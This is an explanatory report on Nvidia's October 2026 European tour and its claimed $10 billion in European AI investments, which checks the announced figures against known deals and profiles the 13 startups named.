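# Nvidia's October 2026 announcement of a further $2 billion in European AI investments

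## Nvidia and the October 2026 tour of Europe

On 13 October 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, said in Paris that the company would announce $2 billion of new investments in Europe within a week, on top of $8 billion over the past year. He named four French startups the same day. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments* reported that he told the audience "Europe needs to get in the race" to develop and use artificial intelligence.

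The speech opened a nine-day tour of four capitals, where Nvidia acted as both a seller and an investor. A dollar figure from the tour may refer to shares or to computing time provided without any transfer of money, and some figures describe plans that nobody had yet signed.

### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia's main product is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for computer games, which requires doing the same small calculation for millions of pixels at once. AI requires much the same kind of work. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by these numbers in big blocks. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a GPU can do thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor handles a few. Developers set the weights through training,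 in which the computer processes an enormous body of text or images and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Running the finished model involves no adjusting, but the computer must repeat the multiplications for every user and every word of the answer.

Large models do not fit on one GPU. The French developer Mistral trained its model Large 4 on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs in European data centres, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia plans $2B in European AI deals in the next week*, on the technology site The Next Web. Large 4 has about a trillion weights, which even at one byte each fill a terabyte, several times the memory of a single GPU. Nvidia therefore sells whole server cabinets in which the GPUs work as one machine, along with the networking equipment and software to connect many cabinets. Sferical One, a Swedish supercomputer that Huang helped to launch on the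 tour, has 16 such cabinets with 72 GPUs each, or 1,152 in all, according to Dagens PS's *Miljarddator i bruk* (2026).

The owners of Sferical One bought their computing capacity, or compute, whereas Huang promised British AI safety researchers $250 million worth as a donation. Under this compute pledge, the researchers would receive no cash but would use the machines of Nvidia's cloud partners over five years. Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that nothing had yet been agreed on the day of the promise.

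### Who buys the chips

AI developers such as Mistral are the obvious customers. Others rent their GPUs from a neocloud, a company that buys GPUs, often with borrowed money, and hires them out. In October 2026, investors were watching CoreWeave, an American neocloud that Nvidia has backed. Basu (2026) reports in *Nvidia's global power play*, for the news site Axios, that CoreWeave's shares and bonds had plunged along with those of other neoclouds, adding to fears that companies borrowing billions for Nvidia's chips may struggle to pay their debts. If neoclouds can't borrow, they can't order more GPUs, so their debt problems affect Nvidia fairly quickly.

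Governments are a newer class of buyer, and Huang has courted them for some time. In May 2025 Nvidia and HUMAIN, a subsidiary of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced a partnership for up to 500 megawatts of AI infrastructure over five years. (The industry commonly measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw.) That October, Nvidia and South Korea announced a larger plan involving the government, Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. FrenchWeb's *Jensen Huang en tournée en Europe* (2026) recounts both deals and cautions that the announcements covered future deployments, not machines already delivered. The same caution applies to most numbers in this business.

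| Buyer or user | Nvidia GPUs | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of Sferical One, Sweden | 1,152 | Running since late summer 2026 |
| Mistral, France | 4,000 | Mistral has trained Large 4 on them |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | 18,000 in a first phase | Plan of May 2025 |
| South Korean government and companies | More than 260,000 | Plan of October 2025 |

The largest of these figures is more than two hundred times the smallest. The two large ones are plans, and the European machines are small compared with them.

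Nvidia calls a data centre built for AI an "AI factory" because it takes in electricity and data and produces something saleable, such as text or predictions. HUMAIN's planned sites are AI factories in this sense. Nvidia already used the image in its pitch to Europe in June 2025, when Caulfield's post on the company's blog, *NVIDIA CEO Drops the Blueprint for Europe’s AI Boom*, referred to "Blackwell-powered factories" (Blackwell is a generation of Nvidia's GPUs) after a speech by Huang in Paris. The term can be confusing in Europe because the European Union also uses it for its own publicly funded AI supercomputing centres, whereas a factory in Nvidia's sense can belong to anyone who pays for it.

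### How large the company is

Dina put Nvidia's market value at about $5.7 trillion in October 2026. That is roughly eight times the value of ASML, Europe's most valuable listed company, which was worth about $700 billion in July. The ratio is approximate because the two figures are three months apart. ASML is a Dutch company in the same industry, and makes the machines that chip manufacturers use to print circuits on silicon. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten Nvidias vd till Sverige* (2026) called Nvidia the world's most valuable listed company by a comfortable margin.

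The $2 billion that Huang promised Europe is about 0.035 per cent of Nvidia's market value, which is the total price of its shares rather than money its managers can spend.

### Why a chipmaker buys stakes in other companies

An equity stake is part-ownership of a company, bought with cash or another asset. According to Dina, Mistral raised €3 billion in its latest funding round, more than any other European technology company has raised in one round, at a valuation above €21 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the investors in that round together hold at most about a seventh of Mistral. They gain if Mistral becomes more valuable and lose if it fails.

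Nvidia's equity holdings reached $99 billion by July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Dina describes them as stakes in companies that buy Nvidia's chips. The increase is not a measure of spending, because it may include higher prices for shares Nvidia already owned. In February, Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a single payment, three times the $10 billion total that Huang claimed for Europe. In the first four months of 2026, it committed more than $40 billion to shares in AI companies, though committed money may be paid in instalments or only after certain conditions are met.

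Nvidia has several motives for these investments, the most obvious being demand for its chips. A young AI company spends much of its money on compute, so an investor that also sells compute can expect some of its money to come back as orders. Hürriyet Daily News noted that Nvidia has invested in Mistral and also supplies the chips for Mistral's data centres. Critics call such arrangements circular financing and question how much of the resulting demand would remain without the supplier's money.

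Basu reads the European tour as an attempt to find buyers beyond the United States and China, among governments and institutions that want their own data centres, at a time when the neoclouds look financially weak. According to FrenchWeb, Huang uses the same method in each country: he meets officials, finds local partners and finances some uses of AI, for which Nvidia supplies the technology. On this reading, the startups need not be big customers themselves, because a robotics or drug-discovery company that does well with AI gives others in its field a reason to buy the same equipment.

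The journalist Mike Butcher (2026) takes a similar view of the choice of companies. In *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*, he argues that the French and British stakes all fit Nvidia's strategic direction, and his title makes plain that he thinks the startups will be most useful to Nvidia.

Nvidia also stands to make an ordinary profit if the shares rise. In Paris, Huang joked that he was "the biggest VC in Europe", meaning venture capitalist, an investor in young companies. The comparison is only partly right, because a venture capital fund earns nothing unless its stakes gain value, while Nvidia could in principle lose money on a stake and still make an overall profit from the chips that the company bought in the meantime.

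Huang's pitch to Europe also relied on open-weight models, AI models whose weights anyone can download, run on their own machines and adapt. Users of a closed model can reach it only through its developer's service. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026. Nvidia has its own open models, called Nemotron, which researchers are to customise on Sferical One. Huang and many others say "open-source", but strictly that term requires more than published weights, since a developer can release those and keep the training data and code private. Open-weight models appeal to a chipmaker because they may be free to download but still need GPUs to run. Dina observed that open weights lower the cost of the model but not the hardware bill, which goes to Nvidia.

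### The stops of the tour

Early reports listed only Paris, London and Berlin. Huang also went to Stockholm, and the full itinerary ran as follows:

- Paris, Tuesday 13 October: Huang announced the French investments to an audience of technology executives and government representatives, and President Emmanuel Macron received him at the Élysée Palace.
- London, Wednesday 14 October: Huang promised the compute for safety research and, in the evening, announced stakes in five startups from the stage of a converted church.
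- Stockholm, Thursday 15 October: Huang was the guest of the Wallenberg group, the investment arm of Sweden's best-known industrial family, at the launch of Sferical One.
- Berlin, Monday 19 October: Huang and Chancellor Friedrich Merz discussed AI and its regulation in public, on the day of an investment summit that Merz hosted.
- Berlin, Wednesday 21 October: Huang gave the keynote at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference.

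The London event took place on Wednesday 14 October, though much of the coverage is dated the 15th. Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026) appeared on the morning of the 15th and placed the event "last night". The compute pledge also dates from the 14th, when trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) reported it in the morning.

The Swedish programme for the 15th left little time for further appearances in London. Huang was scheduled to meet the press in the afternoon on Skeppsholmen, an island in central Stockholm, and address Nordic business leaders in the evening. He shared a stage with Marcus Wallenberg, who chairs Wallenberg Investments, Jenny Nordlöw, who runs the company that operates the supercomputer, and Daniel Ek, the founder of Spotify. The fullest account of their conversation, DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA CEO and Sweden's Technology Leaders Discuss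 Compute's Next Chapter* (2026), came out only on 3 November. Also on the 15th, Euronews' *Nvidia joins Klarna co-founder’s foundation to launch Stockholm AI hub* (2026) reported a second Swedish project, a centre for startups working on health and climate problems.

Around 200 business leaders attended the Berlin summit, where a planned partnership with Nvidia was among the main topics, according to *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026), on the portal deutschland.de. Two German ministries signed a declaration of intent with the company there to develop AI models for robots and industrial plants, ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026) reported. Such a declaration is normally not a contract and does not by itself oblige anyone to pay.

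GTC ran from 20 to 22 October, and Nvidia scheduled the keynote for 11 a.m. on the 21st at the Tempodrom, a Berlin concert venue. Nvidia presented a design for modular computing units that customers can install quickly, and a package of chips and new open-weight models for governments that want to control their own AI. The week Huang had given himself in Paris ended on the 20th, the day before he spoke. That morning, Tech.eu's *Nvidia invests in four German startups* (2026) reported the last group of stakes from the tour and counted them towards a European total of $10 billion.

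## What the $2 billion and the earlier $8 billion count

The $10 billion in Tech.eu's report on the German stakes is the sum of the $2 billion that Huang promised in Paris and the $8 billion from the past year. Dina cited Bloomberg for these two figures. Both Dina and Hürriyet Daily News paraphrased Huang on the money but quoted his remark about the race, so his exact words about the money are less certain.

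Huang described the $8 billion as money that Nvidia had already invested. For the $2 billion he promised only an announcement, and Hürriyet Daily News called the investments "planned deals". Nvidia could keep that promise by publicly naming some companies, whether or not it had invested any of the money yet.

### Announced, signed and paid

An investment in a private company usually goes through three stages, and the press may use the same dollar figure for any of them. First, the investor states its plan, perhaps in a letter of intent, which sets out the terms both sides hope for and generally leaves them free to withdraw. Next, a signed contract commits the investor, though it may still be able to wait until regulators approve the deal or a builder finishes a data centre. Finally, the investor pays, sometimes months later.

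Companies can end up investing much less than they first announce. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia paid $30 billion the following February.

Coverage of the startup stakes from the October tour seldom shows which stage a deal had reached. Tech.eu's *Nvidia to invest in four French startups, makes $250M UK compute donation* (2026) described the French deals as future investments. A day later, Tech.eu wrote that Nvidia was "taking stakes" in the British companies, and by 20 October its headline on the German ones used the present tense. EconoTimes' *Huang Puts Nvidia’s Germany Investment at Nearly $1 Billion* (2026), a short item on a small financial news site, called the same German companies "potential recipients". These differences may come down to headline style, and they do not show whether any of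 the companies had received the money.

None of these reports breaks down the $2 billion either. In *英伟达百亿美元投资落子德国*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 张 reports that Nvidia gave no amounts for the four German stakes. 张 used a post on Nvidia's blog as a source for the company's plans with the German government, so reliance on other newspapers is unlikely to explain the missing amounts. Nvidia may still have itemised the total in a release or filing, but the reports do not mention one.

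On the first day, 鲍's *英伟达黄仁勋欧洲行*, also on Wallstreetcn, gave the figure as $2 billion in its headline and more than $2 billion in its opening sentence. The difference hardly matters by itself, but it means the figure is probably rounded, which limits what anyone can work out from it by subtraction.

### How two figures became one

Euronews added the $2 billion to the earlier $8 billion almost at once. Its *As the US and China race ahead in AI* (2026), published late in the morning of 14 October, the second day of the tour, carried the summary line "Nvidia bets almost $10 billion in Europe". At that point, Huang had not yet announced any of the British or German stakes.

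Writers who combined the two figures could present the total as either past or future investment. In the Portuguese business newspaper Jornal Económico, Pires (2026), in *Nvidia investe nove mil milhões na Europa e apoia quatro startups alemãs*, wrote on 20 October that Nvidia was going to invest $10 billion (€8.9 billion). In the page's web address, all nine billion euros go to four German startups. Tech.eu similarly used the word "pledge" that morning. Both presented the $8 billion that Huang had described as already invested as part of a future commitment.

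Huang described the whole sum as already invested. trend.at's *Nvidia-Chef Huang sieht großes Robotik-Potenzial in Europa* (2026), which carried a report by the Austrian news agency APA on his Berlin keynote of 21 October, quotes him in German as saying that Nvidia had invested nearly ten billion dollars in the past year. In his next sentence, he said that Nvidia had announced stakes in 14 startups in the last week alone. He added that the company had entered into more than 12,000 partnerships in all.

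In eight days the $2 billion had gone from something Nvidia would announce to something it had invested, and the quotation fits several explanations. Nvidia may have paid that quickly, since companies often publicise a deal only after closing it. Huang may also have counted a deal as an investment once Nvidia had announced or signed it, as chief executives commonly do. And because APA translated him, its verb for "invested" may be firmer than the one he used.

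The Associated Press, in a report published by ABC News as *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector and offers tools* (2026), gave the same period but omitted "nearly", reporting that Nvidia had invested $10 billion in "European startups and partners" in the past year. Including "partners" makes it much harder to tell what the total counts. In the same speech, Huang named Siemens, Mercedes-Benz and Audi as partners, all large industrial firms that use Nvidia's technology. With 12,000 partnerships, the term could cover nearly any European organisation that works with Nvidia.

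Other accounts are equally broad. 钛媒体's *黄仁勋：英伟达已向欧洲科技生态投入近100亿美元*, a short report from a Chinese technology site, describes the money as going into Europe's "technology ecosystem". 张 wrote that the nearly $10 billion would support companies, universities and research institutions. If that is right, the total would have to include grants, equipment or computing time as well as equity stakes, because universities don't normally have shares to sell.

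The $2 billion may include the $250 million of compute that Huang promised to British AI safety researchers, but none of these reports makes clear whether Nvidia counted it. At full value it would be an eighth of the total, although none of it is cash.

### Why the 14 startups did not receive $10 billion

trend.at gave the most misleading version of the total in the summary line it added to APA's report, which said Nvidia was putting $10 billion into 14 startups. The article itself quotes Huang correctly, so the mistake seems to come from merging two of his sentences.

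The first of those sentences gives an amount for a year, and the second gives a number of companies for a week, with no amount. The $8 billion also came first. Huang had described it in Paris as already invested, when he had named only the four French companies. For trend.at's summary to be correct, Nvidia would have had to buy nearly all of the 14 stakes long before announcing them, and to have invested in no other European company during the year.

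The article makes that unlikely. It lists the robot maker Neura Robotics and the AI developer Black Forest Labs among Nvidia's German holdings, but neither is one of the four German startups that Nvidia named on the tour. Nvidia also has a stake in Mistral, which is not one of the four French startups it named.

The arithmetic also suggests that the summary is wrong to count the full $10 billion as investment in the 14 startups. That would average about $714 million each, or about $2.9 billion for the four German companies. Yet EconoTimes reported Huang as saying at the Berlin investment summit that Nvidia had invested nearly $1 billion in Germany over the previous year, across all its investments there. EconoTimes is a weak source, and the stakes may not be equal in size, but its figure would have to be wrong by a wide margin for the summary to be right.

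The $2 billion that Huang promised in Paris is a more sensible upper limit for the 14 stakes. That would average about $143 million per startup, or $125 million if the British compute pledge came out of the same money. Both averages assume that the $2 billion included nothing else.

Nvidia named only 13 of the 14 startups: four in France, five in Britain and four in Germany. The other may be Swedish, or Huang may have counted a deal that got little attention. 钛媒体 lists Dublin among the tour's cities but mentions no investment there.

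### The deals behind the earlier $8 billion

The $8 billion can be checked against deals in which Nvidia put its own money into European companies or projects between October 2025 and October 2026. Two large deals fit that description. In October 2025 Nokia, the Finnish maker of telephone network equipment, announced that Nvidia would buy $1 billion of its new shares. In March 2026 Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, announced that Nvidia would invest $2 billion in it.

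These are headline figures from the time of the announcements, and the companies' accounts would better show when the money arrived. The sums are easy to count because Nvidia was to provide all of the money in each case. Some of the $2 billion may be spent outside Europe, however, because Nebius is a European company that also builds data centres in the United States and may use the money to pay for buildings and electricity there.

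Several British announcements date from September 2025, about four weeks too early to fall strictly within "the past year". Nvidia announced £2 billion for British AI startups, roughly $2.7 billion at the time. It also planned to put £500 million (about $0.7 billion) into Nscale, a British neocloud, and signed a letter of intent for a possible $500 million investment in Wayve, a London developer of software for self-driving cars. Huang could reasonably count any of this money that Nvidia paid after October 2025, but he could hardly count all of it without knowing that the startups had received it.

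The £2 billion is the least definite of the three sums. NVIDIA's *The UK's 'Goldilocks Moment for AI'* names five venture capital firms in connection with the programme, including Accel and Balderton Capital. NVIDIA expects the investment to create companies and jobs, but such a programme needs time to find startups. The £2 billion may also include some of the money for Nscale and Wayve, so adding the three sums could count some of it twice.

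The largest project in Germany is a data centre that Nvidia planned with the telephone company Deutsche Telekom. Citing unnamed people who knew of the plans, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, Deutsche Telekom Plan €1 Billion German Data Center* (2025) put the cost at €1 billion ($1.2 billion) and reported that both companies would contribute, but not how they would split the cost. The project went ahead, and Nvidia later described the launch of Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud, which Siemens, Mercedes-Benz and BMW were to use. How much each company paid can't be determined from the launch.

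Mistral's latest round raised €3 billion from all investors combined, or about $3.4 billion at the exchange rate Pires used. Nvidia's stake in Mistral is well known, but this total likewise does not show how much Nvidia invested in the round, or whether it took part.

| Company or project | Country | Date | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia | Finland | October 2025 | $1 billion, all from Nvidia | Headline figure at announcement |
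| Nebius | Netherlands | March 2026 | $2 billion, all from Nvidia | Headline figure at announcement |
| British AI startups | Britain | September 2025 | £2 billion planned | Headline figure at announcement |
| Nscale | Britain | September 2025 | £500 million planned | Headline figure at announcement |
| Wayve | Britain | September 2025 | $500 million, letter of intent | Headline figure at announcement |
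| Data centre with Deutsche Telekom | Germany | October 2025 | €1 billion in total, Nvidia's part unknown | Bloomberg Law |
| Mistral | France | Latest round as of October 2026 | €3 billion in total, Nvidia's part unknown | Dina |
| All German investments | Germany | Year to October 2026 | Nearly $1 billion | EconoTimes |

A strict count, limited to dated deals with a definite amount from Nvidia, includes only Nokia and Nebius. Those two deals total $3 billion, which is $5 billion less than Huang's figure.

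A generous count adds the three British plans in full, assuming no overlap, and reaches about $6.9 billion. Huang's German figure brings the total to almost $7.9 billion. That is close to $8 billion, but the match is unreliable. The total counts a letter of intent as a payment and a programme for startups as money already spent, and it includes September 2025 in a year that began in October. The German figure also covers the period in which Nvidia announced its four new German stakes, which belong to the $2 billion. The count also leaves out Nvidia's contribution to Mistral, which could be large.

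The gap is therefore between a little over $100 million and $5 billion, depending on what counts as an investment. Huang's figure could still be right, because Nvidia buys many stakes in startups without disclosing how much it paid, and enough of those could account for even the larger gap. Its stakes in Neura Robotics and Black Forest Labs would be two examples, if it paid for them within the year.

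Butcher wrote on 15 October that the new British and French cheques had "landed on a portfolio already holding under $200m between them", which is hard to reconcile with the generous count. If he means everything Nvidia had previously invested in the two countries, then very little of the £2 billion had been paid out after a year, Nscale had received only a fraction of its £500 million, and Nvidia's stake in Mistral had been cheap. Nearly all of the $8 billion would have to be elsewhere. He may mean something narrower, such as the money Nvidia had already put into these particular startups. The sentence is too ambiguous to be strong evidence either way, but it is a reason not to assume that the money planned for Britain has been spent.

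### Machines that European buyers pay for

Nvidia also announces projects in Europe that others pay for. In June 2026 it announced 35 AI supercomputers in 23 countries. Normally the owner pays for such a machine and Nvidia receives the money. Its cost belongs in the $8 billion only to the extent that Nvidia paid it.

To settle that, one would need to know who owns each of the 35 machines, who paid for the hardware, and whether Nvidia contributed cash or equipment. Usually the owners buy the computer, as they did with Sferical One in Sweden, so its price is income for Nvidia.

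Nvidia's descriptions often don't make clear who is paying. In a 2025 release, the company said it was "working with" Mistral on a cloud platform with 18,000 Grace Blackwell systems in its first phase, which leaves open who would pay for them. It described the 120,000 Blackwell GPUs planned for Britain as being deployed by "NVIDIA and partners." The partners for the first 60,000 included Microsoft, OpenAI, CoreWeave and Nscale, which use or rent out computing capacity and would presumably pay for it.

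Nvidia was more open about where the money came from in France. In June 2026 it credited the country's progress to billions in investment commitments, including those made through the French state programme France 2030 and at the 2025 AI Action Summit. Those commitments come from the state and many companies, so we can't tell from them how much Nvidia itself contributed.

A rough calculation suggests that Huang left ordinary purchases out of his totals. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the 120,000 Blackwell GPUs for Britain would cost $3.6 billion, excluding buildings, cables and electricity. With the French and German projects and dozens of supercomputers added, European orders would probably exceed $8 billion even before counting the shares in Nokia and Nebius. Huang also said in Berlin that "we" had invested the money, which suggests he meant Nvidia's own spending.

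Nvidia helped to fund the data centre with Deutsche Telekom and presumably also supplied the GPUs, so it was both an investor and a seller in the project. Its contribution may have been cash, or hardware valued at the price another customer would pay. If it was hardware, the announced amount would be higher than the cost to Nvidia, because Nvidia makes its chips for much less than it sells them for. Bloomberg Law's account does not include this detail, and the same uncertainty applies to any part of the $8 billion that went to "partners" rather than into shares.

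### Whether Nvidia reached the $2 billion

Huang's Berlin keynote is the closest thing to a confirmation from the tour itself. If Nvidia had invested $8 billion by 13 October and nearly $10 billion by 21 October, the difference should be close to the promised $2 billion. Basu, writing on the day of the keynote, also put the total at roughly $10 billion.

But the figures are too imprecise for this check. "Eight billion" could mean anything from $7.5 billion to $8.5 billion, and "nearly ten" perhaps $9.5 billion to just under $10 billion, so the difference could be anywhere from $1 billion to $2.5 billion. Euronews also reported "almost $10 billion" on 14 October, when most of the deals were still to come, so Huang may have repeated in Berlin a total that Nvidia had calculated before the tour.

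Nvidia announced investments within the week, as Huang had promised, but whether they were worth $2 billion remains unconfirmed. The only new amount with a definite dollar value was the $250 million of compute, which nobody had yet contracted. The other $1.75 billion would have to come from the startup stakes and from projects such as the Stockholm hub, and checking it would require the price of each stake.

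Nvidia's accounts could narrow this down but probably not settle it. Its financial quarter ended in late October, a few days after the keynote, so stakes it paid for during the tour would fall into that quarter, while those it had only signed for would appear later. But quarterly accounts normally report purchases of private-company shares as a single worldwide total. Nvidia commits billions to such shares in an ordinary month, so $2 billion in Europe would not stand out. Confirming the $2 billion properly would require a list of the European deals by name, with the amount Nvidia had paid for each and the amount it still owed.

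## The startups in which Nvidia took stakes

The coverage of the tour gives no price for any of the 13 stakes that Nvidia announced by name. It gives no percentages either, though it describes the Doctolib holding as a minority stake. More is known about what the companies make and, for some of them, what earlier investors paid, which makes it possible to estimate how much Nvidia could plausibly have spent.

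### The French companies

Doctolib runs a website and an app where patients book medical appointments for free. Doctors pay a subscription for the calendar software. In November 2014, a year after its launch, the company had signed up 1,500 health professionals. It has since won contracts with hospitals, helped organise vaccinations during the pandemic and begun selling medical software. It now claims 520,000 health professionals and 90 million patients in five European countries, according to FrenchWeb's *Nvidia investit dans DOCTOLIB* (2026).

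Doctolib plans to use the new money to speed up work on its own AI models and on assistants for clinicians and patients. An assistant for clinicians might transcribe a consultation and draft notes for the doctor to correct. Doctolib has an advantage over a new company with a similar tool because it can offer the assistant to practices that already use its calendar. Journal du Net's *Nvidia entre au capital de Doctolib pour soutenir l'IA souveraine en santé* (2026) describes the purpose of the stake as supporting sovereign AI in health care. The aim of sovereign AI is for a country to control the data centres, data and models its AI depends on.

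Genesis AI works on robots that need less human direction. An ordinary factory robot repeats movements programmed by an engineer, and fails if a part is a few centimetres out of place. A robot with an AI model uses its cameras and sensors to choose its movements, so it can adjust. Training such a model is difficult because there is no stock of recorded robot movements comparable to the internet text that developers of language models could start with. Robotics companies have to produce their own data in simulations or with real machines.

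Pigment sells businesses planning software with AI features. A finance department can use it to build a budget, change an assumption, such as a price or the number of new employees, and see how the rest of the budget changes. Of the four French companies, Pigment has the least obvious connection to Nvidia's hardware.

Entalpic uses AI to develop advanced materials. Chemists can imagine far more compounds than they can make and test, and exact simulations of how atoms behave take a lot of computing time. A model trained on earlier simulations and experiments can estimate a compound's properties much faster, though less exactly. Chemists then spend their laboratory time on the most promising candidates.

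Coverage of the Paris event did not give the size or valuation of the rounds at Genesis AI, Pigment and Entalpic. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois entreprises françaises de l'IA* gave only the European total, describing the French stakes as part of a $10 billion strategy.

### What Doctolib's lower price shows

Dina reported that a secondary sale in April 2026 valued Doctolib at €3.6 billion, 38 per cent less than the €5.8 billion at which it raised money in 2022. This valuation did not come from Nvidia's purchase.

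In a secondary sale, existing shareholders sell their shares, and the company gets none of the money. The sellers are typically employees or early investors who want cash before the company lists on a stock exchange. In a primary round, the company creates new shares and keeps what investors pay for them, which leaves everyone who already held shares with a slightly smaller fraction of the company.

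Suppose Nvidia had spent a hypothetical €180 million on Doctolib at the April valuation. Buying existing shares would have given it 5 per cent of the company. Buying new shares would have given it 4.8 per cent, because the cash would have raised Doctolib's value to €3.78 billion. The financing is supposed to pay for AI development, and FrenchWeb's account of it suggests that at least part of Nvidia's money bought new shares.

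The €3.6 billion valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. If employees sold 1 per cent of Doctolib for €36 million, the whole company would be valued at €3.6 billion, even though nobody had offered to buy the rest at that price. A valuation based on a small sale can therefore be too high or too low.

Shares also tend to be cheaper in a secondary sale. The seller may be in a hurry, and the buyer often gets less information than an investor who negotiates directly with the company. Investors in funding rounds also commonly receive preferred shares, which entitle them to be repaid before other shareholders if the company is sold for a low price, while employees usually hold ordinary shares without that protection. If the April buyers marked the shares down by a fifth for these reasons, Doctolib as a whole would have been worth €4.5 billion, still 22 per cent below the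 2022 figure. A typical discount therefore probably doesn't explain the entire fall.

The rest of the fall in Doctolib's valuation need not mean that its business has shrunk. Investors paid very high prices for fast-growing technology companies until interest rates rose in 2022, and Doctolib's earlier valuation dates from that year. A company can grow for four years and still be worth less at the end if investors pay less for each euro of revenue. Checking whether this happened would require Doctolib's revenue and profit for both years.

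Dina writes that one of Nvidia's new investments "has already repriced". This is true of Doctolib, but its valuation fell six months before Nvidia bought in, so if anything Nvidia benefited. €100 million of existing shares would have been 1.7 per cent of the company at the 2022 valuation and 2.8 per cent at the April valuation. The price Nvidia paid per share in October could have been higher or lower than either valuation implies.

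### The British companies

Butcher's account of the British companies' earlier funding lists the largest sums for Riverlane, which makes error-correction technology for quantum computers. These computers store information in qubits, which are so sensitive to heat and stray signals that errors occur constantly. Engineers spread one unit of information over many qubits and repeatedly run checks that show signs of an error without destroying the information. A program called a decoder works out which error most likely caused those signs. It has to keep pace with the computer because uncorrected errors accumulate.

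A decoder works best with an accurate description of how often each part of the quantum computer fails. As the hardware drifts, this description goes out of date and engineers have to recalibrate the decoder. Riverlane has shown that GPUs can speed up this recalibration, in a collaboration with Nvidia that began before Nvidia took its stake. Riverlane raised $75 million in August 2024 at a valuation of more than $400 million, bringing its total funding to $125 million. The British government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund was already a shareholder.

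Foresight sells software that predicts the progress of large building projects, and its customers include Google and the data centre company Compass. It claims that one in five data centre owners use its platform, on projects worth more than $100 billion in total. The company raised $25 million in March 2026. Its publicly announced rounds add up to about $30.5 million, but PitchBook, a database of private investments, lists a total of $41 million.

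Boltz builds AI models for drug discovery. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and whether a molecule fits depends on the protein's three-dimensional shape. Boltz-1 predicts such shapes, Boltz-2 also estimates how strongly a molecule will attach, and BoltzGen designs new molecules to fit a chosen target. All three are open-source. In January 2026 the company announced a $28 million seed round and a collaboration with the drug maker Pfizer.

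One of the stakes in Nvidia's European announcement may have gone to an American company, Boltz. Nvidia called it "a London-based AI startup founded by MIT researchers", but Butcher found that every funding database, and the company's own launch coverage, placed it in Boston. Boltz could have moved or opened a London office since January.

Hiverge is a Cambridge company founded by former Google DeepMind researchers. It uses AI to search for better algorithms. Such systems generate many versions of a program, test each for speed and correctness, and use the best as the basis for more. One use is to make AI training faster. Butcher could trace only $5 million in funding for Hiverge, although its backers include Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

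Prima Mente applies AI to brain diseases. Its cofounder Hannah Madan told Nvidia's blog that Alzheimer's "might be 25 different subgroups of disease". Prima Mente hopes to tell these subgroups apart by their biology, because a drug that helps patients in one subgroup could look useless in a trial that mixes all of them. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describes Pleiades 2, a model in development that combines five kinds of biological data. Prima Mente has an allocation of time on Isambard, a publicly funded British supercomputer, for this work. It also uses Nvidia's software to process genetic data, and Nvidia says the startup's models train nearly three times as fast on Blackwell GPUs.

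The earlier funding of Riverlane, Foresight, Boltz and Hiverge totals about $189 million, or $199 million with PitchBook's figure for Foresight. Butcher's ambiguous remark that Nvidia's cheques had landed on a portfolio "already holding under $200m between them" therefore probably refers to what the British startups had raised from all their investors. If so, it does not show how much Nvidia had already spent in Britain, and it is no longer a reason to doubt the larger estimates of Nvidia's earlier European investments.

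### The German companies and the fourteenth stake

Four of the remaining five stakes that Huang counted in Berlin are in Agile Robots, Avelios Medical, Mirelo and Reflex Aerospace. Both 张 and Pires name these four.

Agile Robots, a spin-off from the German Aerospace Center, builds robots for factories, logistics and health care. It says it can train a robot for a new task in hours, while reprogramming a conventional one takes weeks. It starts with a general model and adapts it to each workplace. The company trains its models on data from its own factories, mixed with simulated data and data generated by people. It says many competitors have only synthetic data. Because robot data is scarce, the factories are a real advantage if this works as described.

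Avelios Medical develops AI-based software for running hospitals. Mirelo develops generative AI models for video and sound. Reflex Aerospace designs and builds satellites, with no mention of an AI product of its own. It may use AI in its design work or intend to run models on its satellites, but as described it is the only one of the 13 companies whose main product is not AI or software.

The German holdings that trend.at listed include Neura Robotics, Black Forest Labs, Agile Robots and Reflex Aerospace. The list mixes old and new stakes, since Nvidia almost certainly already held shares in Neura and Black Forest Labs, which it did not name on the tour.

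Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, makes models that generate images from written descriptions. Before October 2026, Nvidia had already included one of the company's open-weight image models in a software template for developers, and had named Agile Robots and Neura in a blog post on German industry. Neither shows that Nvidia owned part of these companies, and the October announcement is the first clear evidence of a stake in Agile Robots.

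The fourteenth company remains unidentified. A further purchase of shares in Neura or Black Forest Labs would fit Huang's wording, since he spoke of stakes announced in the past week and did not say that every company was new to Nvidia. A smaller deal in Stockholm would also fit. According to Butcher, Nvidia also took part in 14 European funding rounds in all of 2025, double the figure for 2024. If all the October deals go through, Nvidia will have roughly matched its 2025 total in about a week.

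### How far the deals had got

The French deals seem to have been the most advanced. Lecourrier.vn's *Le géant américain Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois start-up françaises d’IA* (2026) reported that Nvidia was becoming a shareholder (*entrée au capital*) in all four companies. BFM Bourse's *Nvidia investit dans quatre startups françaises, dont Doctolib et Pigment* reported that Nvidia was concluding agreements to take the stakes, which suggests that the parties had signed contracts or were about to sign them.

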